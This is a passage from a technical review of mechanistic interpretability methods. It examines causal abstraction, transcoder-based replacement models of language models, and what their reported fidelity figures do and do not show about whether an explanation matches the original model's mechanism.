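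Restricting the map α to linear functions avoids the problem. Palumbo and colleagues give an example in which the network stores 1/x where the interpretation has x. Interchange interventions cannot detect the difference, because copying either value from another run has the same effect on the output. An unrestricted α can compute the reciprocal, so the four axioms would not detect it either. If α must be linear, prefix equivalence fails, because a straight line meets the curve 1/x at no more than two points.

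Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map could miss. Restricting the search to linear maps also doesn't solve the problem of unused pathways, since the misleading direction in Makelov and colleagues' example is itself linear. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network is a useful control. If the untrained copy scores just as well, the score is not evidence about what the network learned.

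In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose penalizing an explanation for how hard the network's parts are to interpret. They add the length of a description of the parts and their wiring to the length of the description needed to interpret those parts. Among sufficiently faithful explanations, they prefer the one with the lowest total. They prove that splitting a network into simpler parts lowers the total exactly when it shortens the first description by at least as much as it lengthens the second. Under this rule, a map that carries out the whole algorithm would add a lot to the total, while a simple non-linear map could still be acceptable.

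An explanation counts as faithful only if someone can use it to rebuild each component's function to within ε. Gauderis and colleagues state that rebuilding every component always recovers the behaviour of the whole network. This is true when ε is 0, but otherwise errors can accumulate from one component to the next, as they do in Palumbo and colleagues' analysis. The framework is purely theoretical so far. The effort of interpretation depends on the reader, and the proof that compression makes explanations simpler assumes a measure of length that already ranks networks by how easy they are to interpret.

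### Several explanations of one network

Even with a restricted map, more than one explanation may pass the causal tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the causal tests on the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of the activations. A conclusion about the mechanism is therefore safe only if it holds under every passing explanation that other evidence has not ruled out.

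In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) respond to this problem by comparing sets of networks. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Researchers can then ask whether two networks work in the same way without first describing how either works. If a small network shares its interpretation with a large one, researchers can study the small one as a surrogate.

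Their method creates variants of each network by altering components that do not contribute to the behaviour. It then checks whether a network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, where closeness means how well a linear function can turn one set of representations into the other. If the two networks share an interpretation, each outcome should occur about half the time. If p is the share of comparisons in which the network's own variant is closer, the score is

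congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|,

which is 1 when p is a half and 0 when the variant is always closer.

Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks with known algorithms. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 transformers that implement each program. Congruity was high between networks with the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different programs that sort the list, and 0.01 between programs that sort and programs that count.

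Sun and Toneva then compared language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on the task of completing sentences with the right name. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task, while models within a family use the same one. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not establish why. The results support studying Pythia-160M in place of Pythia-2.8B on this task, although the larger model has about 17 times as many parameters. However, Sun and Toneva made the variants by altering components outside the known circuits, so the scores could be affected if the earlier studies misidentified those circuits.

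They also prove bounds that relate the two kinds of difference. Leaving out terms for approximation error and for differences in the models' outputs, these are

D/(1 + L) ≤ difference between interpretations ≤ D + κ₁ + κ₂,

where D is the difference between the networks' representations and L is how strongly a change in a circuit can affect the representations. Each κ measures how much the networks that implement one interpretation can differ from each other. A large D therefore shows that the interpretations differ. A small D shows that they are similar only if κ₁ and κ₂ are small too, which rules out very abstract interpretations that many dissimilar networks can implement.

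## Replacement models of language models

Palumbo and colleagues wrote their interpretations by hand, one task at a time. A replacement model is trained without reference to a particular task, so researchers can apply it to any text the original language model can process. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes replacement models built at Anthropic for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

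### Sparse features in place of feed-forward layers

A transformer has feed-forward layers between its attention layers, which transform the information at each position separately. The neurons in these feed-forward layers are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that predicts the outputs of the feed-forward layers using a much larger set of units called features. Few features are active at once, and people can often name what a feature responds to, such as the word "digital" or a sum that ends in 5.

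Each feature reads the model's activations at one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that layer and every later one. If aₖ is the list of feature activations at layer k, the prediction for the feed-forward output yₗ is

ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ,

where the matrices D contain learned output weights. Training minimises

Σ ‖yₗ − ŷₗ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c‖dᵢ‖aᵢ).

The first sum runs over layers and measures the prediction error. The second runs over features, where dᵢ contains feature i's output weights for every layer it writes to, and c is a constant. Since tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, the second sum roughly counts the active features, and λ sets the penalty for each. Neither sum depends on how a feed-forward layer computes its output.

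The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features. On average, 88 of them are active for each token (a word or part of a word). Haiku's largest transcoder has 30 million, with an average of 235 active per token.

### The full replacement model

The full replacement model uses the predictions ŷₗ in place of the real feed-forward outputs at every layer and computes attention as usual. Substitutions in earlier layers alter the inputs to later ones, so errors can compound. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the full replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts.

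Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. These prompts were harder than ordinary text, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. Because the original was right on every test prompt, the 50% agreement is also the replacement model's accuracy. An unrelated language model that was right on half of these prompts would have scored the same.

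The result rules out a guarantee that this replacement model always gives the original model's top prediction, because the two models' top predictions differ on half of the test prompts.

### An exact match on one prompt

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the scaling factors in its normalisation steps, and the transcoder's error at every layer, yₗ − ŷₗ. The local model keeps all of these constant and adds the errors back, so each feed-forward output becomes

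ŷₗ + (yₗ − ŷₗ) = yₗ.

The local model's activations and output therefore match the original's exactly on that prompt.

This would be true of any transcoder, including one that had learned nothing. Take the earlier network f(x) = φ(0.8x) + φ(x), which equals 1.8x for positive x, and a useless replacement r(x) = 0. At x = 1 the error is 1.8, and adding it back gives the correct output. But the corrected replacement also outputs 1.8 at x = 0.5, where the network outputs 0.9. In general, if x₀ is the input used for the correction and g is the corrected replacement, then

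f(x) − g(x) = (f(x) − r(x)) − (f(x₀) − r(x₀)).

At another input x, the gap equals the change in the replacement's error between x₀ and x. The exact match at x₀ does not limit that change, however close x is to x₀. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which stays close to a function near one point. The comparison is generous to the local model, because a first-order Taylor approximation also matches the function's slope at that point, while the error terms correct only the value.

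### Reading an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model gets from the prompt to its output. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. With attention and normalisation held constant, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

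A = aₛ × w,

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the combined weight of all direct paths from s to t. A full graph can have millions of these connections. Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and connections that influence the output least, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

Haiku's graph for the prompt "36+59=" shows several parallel paths. One combines a final 6 and a final 9 into a sum that ends in 5, others estimate the size of the sum, and together they produce 95.

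Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features rather than error terms. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that does not come from errors, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt. In one example, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. The replacement score is lower because errors enter at every step. If each node gets 80% of its input from sources other than errors, only 64% of the influence remains after two steps back.

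*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 for transcoders of GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These scores don't measure agreement between outputs, because the graph being scored describes a model with error terms and fixed attention, which gives the right output however low the scores are.

Holding attention fixed also leaves out part of the explanation. When Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer to features that respond to the letter B among the options. It did not show how the model had picked out 1945 as the right year, because that step happened through attention.

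### Interventions on the original

Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a set of hypotheses and test them on the original model. They change a feature's activation, insert the resulting change into the feed-forward outputs over a range of layers, and let the model compute the rest. In the addition example, inverting the features for a final 6 changed Haiku's output to 98, as if it had added the final 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, inverting the features for a final 9 should give 92, but the output was 91.

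They also ran a more systematic test on 20 prompts, removing each feature in the graph in turn and comparing the effect on later features with the influence the graph assigned to the removed feature. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72. The test ignored the sign of each effect, so it measured only how well the graph ranks effects by size.

These interventions also kept the original model's attention patterns fixed. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this nearly guarantees that direct connections pass the test, because the path from one feature to the next is then the same linear calculation in both models. The informative results are the indirect effects, where changing feature A changes B and the change in B then alters C.

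Another test compared how later activations moved when the same change was made in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Even with the best possible scaling, this leaves 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the squared change unexplained. Several layers later, the changes agreed much less, especially in size. Larger transcoders matched the original's top prediction more often but did slightly worse on this test. Choosing a transcoder by its output fidelity could therefore favour one that responds to changes less like the original.

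### What later fidelity figures measure

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, report that a replacement model gave the same top prediction as Qwen-3 0.6B (0.6 billion parameters) in 98.7% of cases. The replacement model used per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer. The researchers tested it on 50 prompts for each of three tasks: extracting facts from a conversation, deciding how to update a stored memory, and answering a question from memory. Each prediction was for a single token after a fixed opening, and 98.7% corresponds to 148 of 150 predictions. The true rate of disagreement on such prompts could be as high as 4.7%, by the Clopper–Pearson interval.

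They do not specify whether the replacement model in this test had error terms or fixed attention, although the model they use for their graphs has both. If the tested model also had both, agreement would be 100%, apart from rounding, regardless of what the features had learned. If it had neither, 98.7% agreement would be good evidence that the features capture what the feed-forward layers contribute on these prompts.

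In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, removing the ten main features for extracting facts or answering questions had no detectable effect. Mao and colleagues cite the 98.7% figure as evidence that a poor transcoder did not cause this. If the test included error terms, the figure cannot support that claim, because those terms would supply whatever the features had missed.

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applies the method to FLUX.1, a model that turns random noise into an image over several steps, guided by a text prompt. FLUX.1's first 19 blocks have separate feed-forward layers for text and image, and the next 38 process the two together. The 32 transcoders used for the graphs cover both kinds of feed-forward layer in the first 16 blocks, so the other 41 blocks have no replacement. The local model again adds the recorded errors and fixes attention, so it too matches the original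 model exactly by construction. Each graph explains one feature at one position and one step, not the finished image.

| Replacement model | Attention | Error terms | Match with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, full | Working | None | 50% of top predictions |
| Ameisen and colleagues, local | Fixed | Added | Exact on one prompt |
| Mao and colleagues | Not specified | Not specified | 98.7% of top predictions |
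| Mazur and colleagues, local | Fixed | Added | Exact on one input |

The interventions on FLUX.1 give better evidence about the original model than the exact match does. Mazur and colleagues replaced only the feed-forward layer that contained the chosen feature and let everything else run normally, including attention. In ten experiments, people labelled pairs of images without knowing which image came from the intervention. In correcting the model's preference for a particular colour, changing features chosen from a graph worked more often than changing the target feature alone. The researchers built about 150 graphs and decided which to keep before they knew whether the interventions would work, which reduces the risk that they reported only successes.

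Circuits small enough for people to read lose much of the original model's behaviour. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, tested this on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They used a score like Rai and colleagues', with a run on a corrupted prompt as the baseline. With 200 feature activations per prompt, their best circuits restored 43% of the original model's preference for the right name in Llama-3.2-1B and 55% in Gemma-2-2B. With 50, the figures were 30% and 34%. Gemma's results varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of 46 percentage points for the 200-activation circuits, so the average is a poor guide to the result on any one prompt.

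### Matching outputs by a different mechanism

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a transcoder can learn a mechanism that the original does not have. The original is a single layer that outputs the absolute value of each input, using two neurons per input:

|xᵢ| = φ(xᵢ) + φ(−xᵢ).

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned essentially the same neurons. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), recur in about 5% of the training data. The original's method needs three active features for p, and the sparsity penalty charges for each. The transcoder learned a cheaper method, a single feature that detects p as a whole and outputs

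p × φ(s(p·x) − b),

where s and b are learned numbers. With s = 1 and b = 2, for example, this feature gives exactly the right output at p. If the first input falls to 0.9, the original's first three outputs are 0.9, 1 and 1, while this feature alone gives 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. Someone reading the transcoder would conclude that the original had memorised p, when only the transcoder had.

The two mechanisms differ in their Jacobians, the tables of how strongly each output responds to each input. At p, each of the original model's outputs responds only to its own input, while the memorising feature makes the first three outputs respond to all three inputs. When Olah added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, the memorising feature disappeared, but some other features remained slightly distorted. Olah presents these results as preliminary and doubts that matching the Jacobians exactly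 is the right target for real models, which spread one feature over many neurons that also represent other features.

Cross-layer transcoders can also use fewer features in another way. The length ‖dᵢ‖ in the penalty grows only as √n when a feature writes equally strongly to n layers, and tanh never exceeds 1. Letting an active feature write to one more layer therefore adds little to the penalty, while activating a new feature there can add up to λ. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows, in a toy model whose steps are known, that the transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with separate one-step connections, and that common sparsity penalties encourage this.

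Suppose a language model, asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, first activates "Texas" and then uses it to find "Austin". A single transcoder feature for the question could write "Texas" at one layer and "Austin" at a later one. The predicted outputs would be right at both layers, but the graph would show no connection from "Texas" to "Austin".

The same paper reports preliminary evidence of this in real language models, where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes give sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues saw a similar difference on a prompt about Copenhagen. The per-layer graph had a path through seven consecutive Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer graph reduced this path to features in the first layer. The reduced graph is easier to read but may hide steps in the original model's computation.

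Mazur and colleagues' transcoders differ more visibly from the feed-forward layers they replace, because they receive the number of the current denoising step as a separate input that those layers don't get. Without this input, the transcoders for text had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. Part of the transcoders' fit therefore comes from information that the original layers would have to extract from their ordinary input.

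### Whether behaviour can identify a mechanism

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that comparing outputs can never show which mechanism a model uses. The earlier networks A and B illustrate this. A transcoder's readable parts may correspond to nothing in the original model, even if the outputs match in every test.

They understate how much a transcoder has to match, since training compares it with the original at every feed-forward layer, not only at the end. Olah likens this to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably force them to be the same algorithm. But the memorising feature also gives the right output for its layer at p, so the stricter comparison rules out some mechanisms but still allows more than one.

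Šekrst and Geld also consider a reply based on an experiment in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Haiku's graph for the question about Dallas contained Texas features, and when the researchers replaced them with California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The answer came from the original model, so the test could have contradicted the graph. If Haiku had gone straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", replacing the Texas features should have had little effect.

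Šekrst and Geld seem right to conclude that such tests leave the problem "reduced and not removed", because the features being changed still belong to the transcoder. The experiment is good evidence that Haiku can use something like "Texas" to find the capital, but it doesn't establish that the transcoder's Texas features correspond exactly to any internal state of Haiku. As with the interventions used to test causal abstraction, an inserted change may also act through pathways that the model doesn't use in ordinary runs. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features well beyond their normal range to change the output, which increases that risk.

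### Worst-case guarantees

The fidelity figures above are either averages over a sample or exact matches on one input, so none is a worst-case guarantee. Ameisen and colleagues write that they "cannot guarantee" that a replacement model has learned the original's mechanisms. The nearest formal results are Ladner and Althoff's bounds for single layers, which do not yet combine into a bound for a whole model.

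A guarantee around one prompt would have to limit how fast the transcoder's error can change. If that error changes by at most K per unit of distance throughout a region around x₀, the corrected replacement is within

ε = K × (distance from x₀)

of the original there, and the margin rule applies. Matching Jacobians during training should make K smaller on typical inputs. But training controls only an average over the data, so someone would still have to prove the value of K for the whole region, and for the original's working attention as well as its feed-forward layers.
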